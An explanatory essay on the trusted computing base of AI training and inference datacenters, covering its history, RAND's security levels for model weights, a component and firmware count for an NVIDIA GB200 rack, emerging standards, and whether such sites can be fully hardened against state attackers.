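# The trusted computing base of an AI datacenter: what must be trusted, and whether it can be secured

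## What a trusted computing base is

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is everything in it that can break the system's security by failing or by coming under an attacker's control. It can include chips, programs, people and firmware, which is software stored in a device and run below the operating system. A TCB is always defined for a stated security property, such as "nobody outside the company can copy this file". Anything outside the TCB can misbehave, even maliciously, without breaking that property.

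In a datacenter that trains and runs large AI models, the most important files hold the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The US research organization RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, singled them out because they are the product of all the computing, data and improvements in method that went into the model. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. Besides the secrecy of the weights, this report considers integrity, meaning that nobody tampers with training or with the running model.

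A thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights, and training and using the model put copies in many places. A training run starts with random weights, which the software spreads over the memory of thousands of accelerator chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) because a single chip cannot hold a frontier model. The chips repeatedly adjust the weights and exchange intermediate results across a network. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy in storage from which the run can resume after a fault, so a long run can leave many copies behind. The finished weights also go to storage, preferably encrypted. To run the model (inference), servers fetch the weights, decrypt them and keep them in GPU memory while they answer requests. RAND estimated the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes and considered five environments in which they need protection: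 training, research such as fine-tuning, the company's internal use, the public interface for customers, and sites where another organization runs the model.

### From design principles to the Orange Book

The idea of a trusted base grew out of time-sharing, which let people with different security clearances, or none, use one machine at once. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson's company proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

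Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for keeping protection mechanisms small three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which listed eight design principles. By then, in penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems, users had managed every time to write programs that reached data they had no right to. The first principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. People notice an ordinary bug because something stops working, but they don't notice a flaw that opens an unwanted path to data, because normal work never involves trying that path. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that finding such flaws requires inspecting the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which only succeeds if the design is small. Least privilege, another of the eight, gives each program and user only the access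 that the job needs. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit.

MITRE, a US research contractor, was using the phrase "trusted computing base" by 1979. The Defense Department made it official in 1983 with the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The revised edition (Department of Defense, 1985) defines the base as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. It adds that correct enforcement depends solely on those mechanisms and on administrators entering the right settings, such as a user's clearance. Since enforcement already depends on administrators, counting people as part of the base extends the definition only slightly.

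A mechanism that met all of Anderson's conditions was already called a "security kernel". But many commercial systems had protection code that was too large or too tangled to analyze fully, and the Department of Defense wanted to grade those systems too. "Trusted computing base" therefore covers whatever enforces security, even if that is the whole machine. When a manufacturer added security to an existing product, the base tended to include most of the product. The Department limited such products to the lower grades, reasoning that nothing so complex can be tested exhaustively. The higher grades were for systems with a base simple enough for evaluators to analyze.

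The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) described the grading scheme as "only an interim stage", and the Department cancelled it in 2002, after the international Common Criteria had replaced it. The point about size outlasted the scheme, and Ryan Hurst's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* traces it from Saltzer and Schroeder through the Orange Book to seL4, an operating-system kernel small enough for its developers to prove correct in 2009.

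### Trusted does not mean trustworthy

A component is "trusted", in the sense used in "trusted computing base", if its failure can cause the security property to fail. The term doesn't imply a good opinion of the component, as it would in ordinary speech. A component is "trustworthy" if there is good reason to expect it to hold up. A management chip that can rewrite the software on its server is fully trusted, even if its firmware is ten years old and has never been audited. A long list of trusted components is undesirable because each one is another part whose failure can break the property.

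Bell and LaPadula used "trusted" bluntly in this sense in their mathematical model of secrecy, on which the Orange Book drew. One of the model's rules forbids a program that reads secret data from writing to less secret places, where the data could leak. A "trusted subject" is a program exempt from this rule. The exemption may be justified, since a routine that declassifies documents has to break the rule to do its job, but a flaw in that one program can undo the rule's protection for everyone's data.

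The Department of Defense made the word "trusted" ambiguous by also using it as praise. The same glossary defines a "trusted computer system" as one with sufficient safeguards to handle sensitive information. Product names such as "trusted execution environment" are ambiguous in the same way.

Engineers can check some of what they depend on. When a server starts, each piece of code can verify the next before handing over control. The first component, called the root of trust, must be trusted without being checked because nothing earlier can check it. Attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, of what code and settings it is running, which someone elsewhere can compare with what they expected. Hurst argues that a small, carefully written program is worth little without attestation, because an attacker could swap in a lookalike. But attestation only identifies the code, which may still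 have flaws, and it adds the hardware that signs the report to the trusted computing base.

Hurst points out that older designs assumed that whoever relied on a boundary also controlled the layer beneath it. A company that rents computing does not control that layer. The cloud operator's firmware, hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several customers) and building all sit below the tenant's software, and the tenant mostly has to accept them as they are.

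### The base changes with the property

The cooling controller in a machine hall is a small networked computer that reads temperatures and sets pumps and fans. If the property being protected is availability, meaning that the datacenter keeps working, the controller is in the trusted computing base, because anyone who controls it can cut the cooling and force the servers to slow down or switch off.

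The same controller hardly matters for the secrecy of the weights. It never holds them, so an attacker who fully controls it can overheat the hall but can't read the weights. This assumes that the controller's network doesn't give the attacker a route to other systems. If someone has connected the cooling system to the network from which administrators manage the servers, an attacker can use a captured controller to attack the servers. The controller then stays out of the base only if a switch or firewall separates the two networks, and that device becomes part of the base. Leaving one component out generally means relying on another. This may be why RAND, although it was writing only about theft of weights, wanted organizations at the middle of its five security levels to secure the full supply chain, down to "the air conditioners".

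The cooling controller is perhaps in the base for integrity, depending on how well the training software catches errors. Chips that run too hot can make arithmetic errors, and an attacker who controls the cooling might be able to cause some. Steering a model toward a chosen behavior this way seems far-fetched. Quietly spoiling part of a training run seems less so, though chips normally protect themselves by slowing down first, and good training software checks for corrupted results.

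Any count of what an AI datacenter has to trust therefore needs to state first which security property is meant and, for secrecy, which secret is being kept. The weights are a huge file that nobody can memorize and that is hard to move unnoticed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes the research know-how behind a model as scattered over source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a brief talk or a glance at a screen. The trusted computing base for keeping this know-how secret would include much of the research staff.

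### The size of the base and the attack surface

The trusted base is easy to confuse with the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can reach a system and try to influence it. The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, in advice that Hurst quotes, names the two separately when he says defenders should "prioritize reducing attack surface and trusted computing bases".

The start-up code in a processor's read-only memory is in the base for nearly every property, yet an outsider has almost no way to touch it. The web page through which customers send prompts is open to the whole world. If it only passes text back and forth and has no access to the weights, an attacker can take it over without getting the file. (The attacker could still question the model at length and train an imitation, which RAND counts among the ways to steal a model.)

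Defenders can also shrink the attack surface without shrinking the trusted computing base, or the reverse. Switching off a server's unused network ports narrows the attack surface but removes nothing from the base. If the weights are encrypted before they reach the disks, the disks' firmware no longer has to be trusted to keep them secret, though whatever holds the keys does. Attackers can still reach the disks as easily as before.

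In practice the two tend to grow together, because each trusted part has flaws in its code and needs interfaces to be useful. It usually needs updates too, and the channel that delivers them can be used to replace all of its code. Each part also adds people who can change it, including its developers, the vendor's staff who hold the signing keys, and the technician who can plug a cable into it.

Suppose a system has 100 trusted parts, each with an independent 99 percent chance of having no flaw an attacker could use. The chance that all 100 have no such flaw is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Real parts share code, so they are not independent, and nobody knows the true percentages. Attackers also cannot reach many flaws, so reducing the attack surface helps even if the base stays the same size. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack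 surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." Defenders still cannot take much comfort, then, from not having found a bug in the exposed part.

### Attackers and security levels

Whether a trusted computing base is good enough depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and capabilities behind a single operation, and defined a security level to match each.

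| Capacity | Who is typically behind the attack | Level | What the system should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Organized crime and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 | Most of their standard operations |
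| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | SL5 | Most of their top-priority operations |

Insiders first appear at OC3, so the designers of an SL2 system have in effect assumed honest staff, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to such a system. The gap between OC4 and OC5 is wider than the table shows. The top states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations, each with up to roughly 1,000 specialists, years of work and a budget of $1 billion.

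Higher levels also call for more independent layers of defense: two at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5. With several layers, a single failure in the base need not be fatal. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same idea as separation of privilege, with the example of a bank deposit box that opens only with two keys. An attacker has to defeat every layer if the layers are independent, but any chip or administrator they share is a single point of failure.

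RAND based the levels largely on the judgment of about 30 experts it interviewed. The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND made a weaker claim for SL5 than for the other levels. It wrote that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that this "could plausibly be claimed" for SL5. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach, though RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a purpose-built design for it. The levels all concern theft of the weights. RAND left tampering out of scope, so a datacenter's rating does not measure the integrity of the models it trains.

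## What an AI datacenter has to trust, counted layer by layer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on security guidelines for AI datacenters, and its first draft contains a useful map of one. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which NIST numbered SP 800-239, divide the computing side of the site into four zones:

- The computing zone holds the servers with their accelerators, and the fast networks that join them into one large machine.
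- The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models. It also exchanges data with outside systems.
- The access zone is where users and administrators log in and where customers' requests arrive, through a gateway that passes each request to a server. Bulk data enters and leaves here too.
- The management zone holds the tools with which administrators configure servers, schedule jobs, manage identities and watch for attacks.

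An attacker in any of these zones has some route to the weights. The storage zone holds the weights file, and the computing zone processes it in readable form. An attacker in the management zone could replace the software on the machines that hold the file, and stolen weights would leave through the access zone.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only part of the trusted computing base. It describes threats from suppliers and insiders, but leaves the supply chain, personnel, the building, and the control systems for power and cooling to related NIST work. NIST took comments until September 25, 2026, and the draft's publication history lists only the July 27 version.

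### From storage to a GPU's memory

We can find the trusted parts by following one finished model from storage to the chips that run it. We use NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), as the example because NVIDIA publishes the firmware manuals. We assume that the company storing the model encrypted its weights first.

The storage servers run their own operating system and storage software, and each drive has a controller with its own firmware. If the weights are encrypted and the keys are kept elsewhere, an attacker who controls all of this still can't read the weights, but can delete the file or deliver an old copy. An old copy decrypts correctly because the company encrypted it too. The datacenter therefore needs a protected record, separate from the storage system, of which version is current. Without one, an attacker could, for example, restore a version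 from before the model's safety training.

The file then crosses switches and network cards. AI clusters rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. This makes transfers fast, but the operating system can't check each one, and whoever controls the card's firmware may be able to access memory. Some cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField-3, have their own processor cores and run their own operating system. An attacker on the network can't read the weights while they are encrypted, but can read and alter any traffic between servers that the operator leaves unencrypted for speed.

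Several layers of code have already run on the receiving server by the time the weights arrive. A root-of-trust chip checks the first firmware when the power comes on. The boot firmware, usually of a type called UEFI, sets up the hardware and loads the operating system's kernel, which controls the memory. Guo and Tomlinson point out that malicious code in the boot firmware can survive a wiped or replaced disk. Anyone who controls the kernel can normally read whatever is in the server's main memory, including decrypted weights. On a rented machine there may also be a hypervisor beneath the kernel, with the same power over every customer's work. (Confidential computing, which runs work in a hardware-isolated environment, tries to take the kernel and hypervisor out of this position.)

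The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's board. Administrators can use it to switch the server on and off, change its boot settings and install firmware, even when the operating system is down. The BMC doesn't need to handle the model weights, but an attacker who controls it may be able to install boot firmware that copies them later, unless the root-of-trust chip rejects that firmware.

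The server needs a key to decrypt the weights. A key service releases it after an identity service confirms that the request comes from a machine entitled to the key. These services don't need to handle the weights either, but anyone who can issue false identities can pose as an entitled server and get the key.

The weights now move into GPU memory. The GPU driver, part of which runs inside the kernel, arranges the transfer and controls which program may use which part of that memory. NVIDIA has moved much of the driver's work to a controller that is built into the GPU and runs its own firmware. This layer also has to clear the memory between jobs, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that if this is done badly on shared hardware, the next customer may find remnants of the previous job's data.

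Each GPU runs a slice of the model and exchanges intermediate results with the others over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection inside the rack. The NVLink switches probably matter less than the GPUs for secrecy, because intermediate results aren't weights. But they matter a great deal for integrity, since an attacker who could alter those results would change what the model computes.

All of this supports a program that usually runs in a container, which isolates it from other programs on the same machine. The container runtime starts the container, and a job scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes chooses the servers and gives the program access to its files. An attacker who controls the scheduler can copy the weights without breaking any encryption, by starting a job that is authorized to load them. AI libraries such as PyTorch run inside the same program as the weights and have full access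 to them by design.

Monitoring tools run on every server, and some have administrator rights so that they can read data from the kernel and the GPUs. They are easy to overlook because they play no part in running the model. NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026), a parts list for the company's cluster systems, has 43 separately versioned software items for the GB200, not counting those it lists as firmware. Eight are for observability, as many as for Kubernetes and its add-ons. The list leaves out PyTorch and the other AI libraries, which add to the total. Guo and Tomlinson want AI datacenters to log and monitor more than supercomputer centers do, which is sensible, but each monitoring program with administrator rights enlarges the trusted base.

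### The layers and their sizes

The line counts in the following table are rough estimates for public source code. They date from about 2025, except the count for NVIDIA's kernel modules, which is for their first release in 2022. Sizes in MiB (about a million bytes each) are for firmware packages from January and February 2025 and come from NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process*.

| Layer | What it does | Who makes it | What an attacker in control could do to the weights | Size |
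|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage servers and drives | Keep checkpoints and finished weights | Storage vendors, drive makers | Delete them or return an old version; copy them if unencrypted | Varies; drive firmware is closed |
| Network cards and switches | Carry data between servers | Mostly NVIDIA in this example | Copy or alter unencrypted traffic; possibly reach memory | Card and switch-chip firmware is closed |
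| Host processor and boot firmware | Start the server and load the kernel | NVIDIA, building on the public EDK II code | Load a kernel that copies or alters them | EDK II: over 1 million lines (estimate) |
| BMC | Gives remote control of power, settings and firmware | NVIDIA, building on the public OpenBMC code | Install altered boot firmware, if nothing rejects it | 64 MiB package, including a Linux kernel |
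| Kernel or hypervisor | Controls memory and devices | Linux developers, Canonical, NVIDIA, cloud operators | Read or change them in main memory | Linux: about 40 million lines (estimate) |
| GPU driver | Arranges transfers and divides GPU memory | NVIDIA | Read or change them on their way to the GPU | Open kernel modules: about 1 million lines (estimate); other parts are closed |
| GPU firmware and on-chip controller | Run the GPU itself | NVIDIA | Read or change them in GPU memory | Closed |
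| GPU-to-GPU links | Exchange results within the rack | NVIDIA | Alter results; copy any weights that cross | 93 MiB in three packages, without the switch operating system |
| Container runtime and job scheduler | Start programs and give them access to files | NVIDIA, open-source projects | Start a job that copies them | Kubernetes: over 1 million lines (estimate) |
| AI libraries | Do the model's arithmetic | Open-source projects, NVIDIA | Read or change them directly | PyTorch: over 1 million lines (estimate) |
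| Identity and key services | Decide who gets the decryption key | Cloud operators, specialist vendors | Give the key to an impostor | Varies |
| Monitoring tools | Report faults and suspicious activity | NVIDIA, open-source projects | Read them, if the tool has administrator rights | Varies |

The table gives no line count for OpenBMC because it has no clear boundary. OpenBMC is a set of build instructions for assembling a whole Linux system from many separate projects, and each server maker picks different ones. Most of any total would also be the Linux kernel, which is already counted.

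Line counts also overstate what a given server runs. Most of the Linux source is drivers, nearly all for hardware the server doesn't have, and an operator can leave those out. The rest is still very large compared with code that anyone has proved correct. The seL4 kernel, for example, has roughly 10,000 lines, about one four-thousandth of the Linux total.

Outsiders can measure only the finished file for much of the firmware. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300, a later version of the rack, list a source archive for the driver's kernel module but a signed package for the BMC firmware. The signature proves that the package came from NVIDIA and hasn't been altered since, but it doesn't let a customer read the code. The firmware in GPUs, network cards, switch chips, root-of-trust chips, drives and power supplies is usually closed in this way. Even when a maker starts from public code, as with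 the BMC, it may not publish its additions, and a customer can't easily confirm that the installed file matches any published source.

### Counting one rack

The GB200 rack contains 18 compute trays, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, an overview of the system. Each tray is a server with two CPUs and four GPUs. The rack also has nine NVLink switch trays, two switches for the management network, and shelves of power supplies.

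NVIDIA's manual for updating the compute tray includes a printout of the firmware in one tray, with a version number for each of the 33 entries. The four GPUs account for eight entries, because each has its main firmware and a small separate store of configuration data. Other entries cover six network cards or chips, two management controllers, two CPUs, and the UEFI boot firmware. The rest are for programmable logic chips, a switch that connects components inside the tray, and six root-of-trust chips that guard other chips.

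NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL Update Examples* shows the same kind of printout for a switch tray, with 16 entries. The rack therefore has 18 × 33 + 9 × 16 = 738 firmware entries.

Some of the 738 entries aren't separate devices. The configuration stores are part of the GPUs, the UEFI entry is code that runs on the CPUs, and one or two of the switch tray's entries may not be separate chips. Removing these leaves an estimated 600 to 650 separate devices with firmware. The count also omits the compute trays' drives, the power shelves, the two management switches and any cooling equipment, all of which can have firmware.

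The count is similar for NVIDIA's newer generation. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72 Update Examples* lists 41 entries for a compute tray, five of them for drives, and 13 for a switch tray. Excluding drives, as in the earlier count, the compute tray has 36 entries, up from 33, and the switch tray has fewer than before.

NVIDIA's update guide for the GB200 lists only ten firmware files for a whole rack, including the network cards and power shelves, but some of these are bundles. Sorting the printouts by component and version gives about two dozen different kinds of firmware that an auditor would have to read for the trays. The power shelves add a few more, since NVIDIA buys them from two makers, Delta and LiteOn, which have separate firmware.

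The two numbers can differ greatly, as with the root-of-trust chips. These have 6 entries in each compute tray and 6 in each switch tray, or 162 in the rack. In the two printouts behind this count, all of them have the same version of the same firmware, though another of NVIDIA's printouts shows two versions within a single compute tray.

### Scaling to 100,000 GPUs

NVIDIA sells these racks in groups. Its *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a standard building block of eight racks, or 576 GPUs. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need 1,389 racks, or about 174 blocks. The site figures below are estimates, made by multiplying the figures for one rack by 1,389 and rounding. They assume that the whole site uses the same model of rack.

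| | One rack | 100,000-GPU site (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 100,000 |
| CPUs | 36 | 50,000 |
| Compute trays | 18 | 25,000 |
| Switch trays | 9 | 12,500 |
| Management controllers | 45 | 62,500 |
| Network-card entries | 108 | 150,000 |
| Root-of-trust entries | 162 | 225,000 |
| All firmware entries | 738 | 1,025,000 |
| Kinds of firmware in the trays | About 24 | About 24 |

The site total is a low estimate because it excludes the storage servers, the switches between racks, the servers in the management and access zones, and everything that the rack count left out. All of these add instances (copies of firmware in particular machines), and some add new kinds. A real site also grows over several years and may mix generations. In NVIDIA's parts list of July 2026, the four systems (B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) each have different versions of the BMC and boot firmware, though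 all four use the same firmware for one model of network card. The whole site is more likely to have low hundreds of kinds than low dozens, but that is a guess.

For software flaws, the number of kinds of firmware matters more than the number of copies. A flaw that an attacker finds in one version of the BMC firmware is present in every tray that runs it. Likewise, one careful audit by the defender covers every copy. Auditing a few dozen kinds of firmware is a lot of work, but not an unreasonable amount for auditors with access to the source code.

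The number of instances matters when someone tampers with individual machines. An audit of the GPU firmware doesn't show whether a particular tray is running the audited version, or whether someone replaced a chip while the tray was in a warehouse. Attestation can check the firmware version automatically on components that support it. Detecting a replaced chip may require physical inspection, which nobody can do thoroughly for a million items. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly at the scale of current AI datacenters, so spare parts keep arriving and each one must also be checked.

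How many instances an attacker must compromise depends on whether the target is secrecy or integrity. For secrecy, one rack may be enough if it serves the whole model, because its memory holds the complete weights. So every rack that loads the model must be secure. For integrity during training, a single bad GPU could also be enough in principle, since its results flow to the others. Guo and Tomlinson describe accidental errors of this kind, called "silent data corruption", in which a defective processor returns a wrong answer without reporting a fault. They cite Google's use of software checks, hardware screening and redundancy against it. Those measures should also catch some crude tampering, but they are designed for random faults, and an attacker could try to keep each change too small to detect.

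### How AI clusters differ from ordinary server halls

Ordinary datacenters also have BMCs, boot firmware, kernels and schedulers, but the machines in an AI cluster depend on each other much more closely. A website can lose a server without much trouble, but Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Operators therefore use software that detects faults and restarts work automatically. NVIDIA's parts list includes "Autonomous Hardware Recovery" and "Autonomous Job Recovery". This software needs wide powers over servers and jobs, so it belongs in the trusted base for availability at least, and probably for integrity.

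Traffic inside the cluster is also harder to monitor. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explains that conventional defenses look mainly at traffic entering and leaving a datacenter. Companies also divide the internal network into segments and place inspection devices between them. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, at volumes that make these methods much less useful, and the networks joining them have no points at which to inspect traffic or enforce rules. An intruder's transfer of weights from one server to another may therefore look like normal traffic.

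The exits are easier to guard. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security sites limit the rate at which data can pass through the gateways. At 10 megabits per second, for instance, one terabyte takes more than nine days to leave. Because the weights are so large, the limit slows their theft even if many parts inside are compromised. The device that enforces the limit becomes one of the most important trusted parts of the site, and the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

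Management networks connect almost everything. Nobody can maintain 25,000 compute trays one at a time, so under NVIDIA's update manual, administrators set the BMC login once for a whole category of trays and can then update the firmware of many trays with one command. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier" because a break-in there can spread across the cluster. It recommends treating them as "Tier-0", the class that gets the strictest protection. Large ordinary clouds also have shared management networks, so the difference is one of degree, but in an AI cluster the intruder gets a route to a single, extremely valuable file that sits in many of the machines at once.

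An AI datacenter also depends on a small number of suppliers. In the GB200 rack, NVIDIA designs the CPUs, GPUs, network cards and NVLink switches, and provides the drivers and cluster-management software. Other companies supply some lower-level components. For an eight-GPU server, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.12.1* lists firmware for an internal switch from Broadcom, a network card from Intel, power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, and drives from Micron. But a buyer who dislikes one company's security practices can't easily switch suppliers for the main parts, and the Foundation for American Innovation argues that this weakens buyers' bargaining power.

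Having fewer suppliers also means fewer companies to trust and fewer kinds of firmware to audit, but layers of defense from one supplier may not be independent. RAND asked for eight independent layers at its highest security level. If the same company writes the firmware for the GPU, the network card and the chip that checks them both, someone who steals that company's signing keys might get through several layers at once.

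What must be trusted also depends on how a company uses its cluster. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in clusters shared by several organizations, where customers want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the weights protected, and the datacenter's operator has to guard against hostile code from either of them. One party's trusted base can therefore include a component that another party considers a likely attacker. When a training run is too large for one building, companies link several sites by long-distance fiber, and the equipment along those lines becomes a target. Whether that equipment belongs in the trusted base depends on whether the sites encrypt and authenticate the traffic between them.

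### What the standards cover

Security standards are one way to make sure somebody is responsible for each trusted part. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used ones, including NIST's general catalog of controls (SP 800-53) and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a datacenter that has one owner and only trains frontier models. It found that none of them was designed for AI training, though many of their controls still apply. The standards don't list weights, checkpoints or training runs as things to protect, and they have no common terms for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a run. Companies therefore either treat an AI cluster as an ordinary datacenter or improvise their own controls, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the cluster's security.

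The think tank proposes an overlay, a version of a general catalog adapted to one kind of system. NIST has already produced one for supercomputers, SP 800-234, with other agencies, national laboratories, companies and universities. Guo and Tomlinson plan to draw on it for AI datacenters, and much of their draft compares the two kinds of machine to see what would have to change. They present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so an operator can't yet certify anything against it. They conclude that established standards for AI datacenter security are lacking.

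Europe has made more progress on requirements. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) summarizes TS 104 033, a specification for computing platforms that host AI, published by the European standards body ETSI. The specification bans remote access to "root" accounts, which have full control of a machine, and calls for secure boot, in which a machine checks its software as it starts. It also asks for isolation between users who share an accelerator, and for a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained.

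Some of these requirements would change what is in the trusted computing base. ETSI's security services include decryption bound to particular hardware, so storage no longer has to be trusted to keep data secret, but the chip that holds the key does. The specification also calls for training to resume after failures and cyberattacks, which in practice means saving copies of the model as checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards give too little guidance on who may read or change these checkpoints.

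None of the requirements Help Net Security describes would make the trusted computing base much smaller. A site could probably meet them all and still have a million firmware entries, most of them in code its operator has never seen.

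## The view that such a datacenter cannot be fully hardened

Hardening a system means removing its flaws and closing off access that nobody needs. Some people who work on AI security think no one can harden a large AI datacenter thoroughly enough, because it has too many trusted parts and its likely attackers are too capable. They disagree about how strongly to state this view.

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, gives a fairly moderate version of this view. Ladish worked on security at the AI company Anthropic and Heim on AI governance at the research group GovAI, but they wrote in a personal capacity. They expected states to hack companies developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) and those companies' suppliers. They worried most about complexity. The paper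 on GPT-3, an early large language model, had 31 authors. Each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models, and the code usually runs on cloud infrastructure with many components. A malicious browser plugin on one laptop could let an attacker steal source code.

Ladish and Heim thought that keeping ordinary criminals out of such a project was difficult but not extraordinarily so, while keeping out a state was "extremely difficult". They noted that most earlier attempts to secure something this complex had failed, even when the stakes were as high as in the Manhattan Project. They didn't call keeping states out impossible, and they wanted AI companies to invest heavily and start early because security is hard to add later.

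Some readers who commented on the essay were more pessimistic. One, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, said that truly secure infrastructure would require a company to design, make and run its own hardware and to use software mathematically proven correct. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than the company might have spies on its staff. Neither of the commenter's employers came close to this. They wrote their own firmware for most devices and inspected finished equipment, but they simply trusted Intel and AMD. The commenter doubted that anyone could keep out a hostile state without another state's help.

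Participants in a later forum exchange debated a more exact target, an 80 to 90 percent chance that a state fails to steal the weights within two years, even if the theft is among its top few cyber operations. One participant, who had worked in formal security, thought that no measures could reach even 80 percent for a file in regular use, not even those RAND lists for Security Level 5 (SL5), its highest level. The participant also thought that companies would never accept RAND's isolation and supply-chain rules. These were judgments from experience, given without an estimate or a worked example.

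### The argument in five premises

None of these people set the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Every trusted part can break the security property if it fails.
2. The number of flaws grows with the size of the code.
3. The operator cannot inspect some of the parts.
4. Parts change faster than anyone can review them.
5. The defender has to protect every part, while the attacker needs only one way in.

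A large enough trusted computing base will therefore nearly always contain a way in, and an attacker with enough time and money will probably find it.

By definition, every trusted part can break the property, so the dispute is over which parts have to be trusted. A developer's laptop has to be trusted to keep the weights secret only if someone who controls it can use it to reach them, and a company can make that much harder. Anthropic's web page of changes to its safety policy describes plans from October 2024 to give researchers tools that don't touch the weights directly (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who needed direct access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason and getting approval.

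Closed firmware and chips aren't necessarily flawed, but they are a serious problem for the defender because the operator has no good way to check them. A rich operator can replace some of the firmware, as the commenter's employers did for network cards and hard disks, but hardly any operator can replace the processors.

The premise about change seems especially strong for AI software. The same commenter described it as a jumble of drivers, libraries and frameworks, much of it from public repositories with little policing. Anthropic's 2024 plans included scanning every incoming package, which helps against known problems but is far from a full review. An operator could stop updating, but then attackers could use flaws that newer versions have fixed.

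The premise that an attacker needs only one way in applies better to tampering than to theft, because a thief must also get terabytes of data out. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic put a lot of its security effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. (Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the latest rewrite of its safety policy, but gives his own views.) A saboteur doesn't need to move anything large out of the building.

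Ladish and Heim supported their case with past break-ins. In 2020, hackers manipulated a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. A group called Lapsus$ later broke into NVIDIA, probably also by deceiving people. Teenagers may have carried out both attacks, and Ladish and Heim thought that good security practices could have stopped them or made them much more expensive. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how well a careful defender could do.

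Their other example, the NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, is better evidence. It could take full control of an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything, and states paid millions of dollars for it. Apple had plenty of money and good reasons to prevent this, and still failed. But a phone, unlike a server holding weights, has to accept messages from strangers. We also can't infer how often such attacks succeed from a list of successful break-ins, because the failures mostly stay secret.

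### How small risks add up

The earlier calculation for 100 trusted parts has a general form. Suppose a datacenter depends on n kinds of trusted part, and each has a probability p of giving an attacker a way in during a given year. If the kinds fail independently, all n get through the year safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one break is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Engineers call this a series model because the whole system fails if any one part fails. The table assumes 200 kinds of firmware, in line with the earlier guess of low hundreds for a large site.

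| Yearly chance for each kind (p) | Chance of a break in one year (P) | Chance of a break in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.026% | 5% | 10% |

To hold the overall yearly risk at 5 percent, the yearly risk for each kind has to stay below about 0.026 percent, or roughly one break in 3,900 years. The target from the forum exchange is to keep the weights safe for two years. A 90 percent chance of doing so also requires a limit of about 0.026 percent a year for each kind, while an 80 percent chance requires about 0.056 percent.

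Nobody could easily confirm such a low figure from experience. If an operator ran all 200 kinds for ten years without a break, it would have 2,000 part-years of good results. But if the true figure were 0.1 percent, which is nearly four times too high, there would still be about a one in seven chance of seeing no breaks in that time. The operator would also have to be sure it had noticed every break.

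### Where the series model goes wrong

The biggest problem is that nobody knows p, which also varies with the attacker. A network card that is safe from criminals for decades may not be safe from a team of specialists who spend two years on it.

The parts also won't all have the same p, so a large number of parts is not always the main source of risk. Suppose 199 of the 200 kinds have a yearly chance of only 0.01 percent, and the last has a chance of 50 percent. P is then about 51 percent, nearly all of it due to that one part. An operator should fix that part before the other 199.

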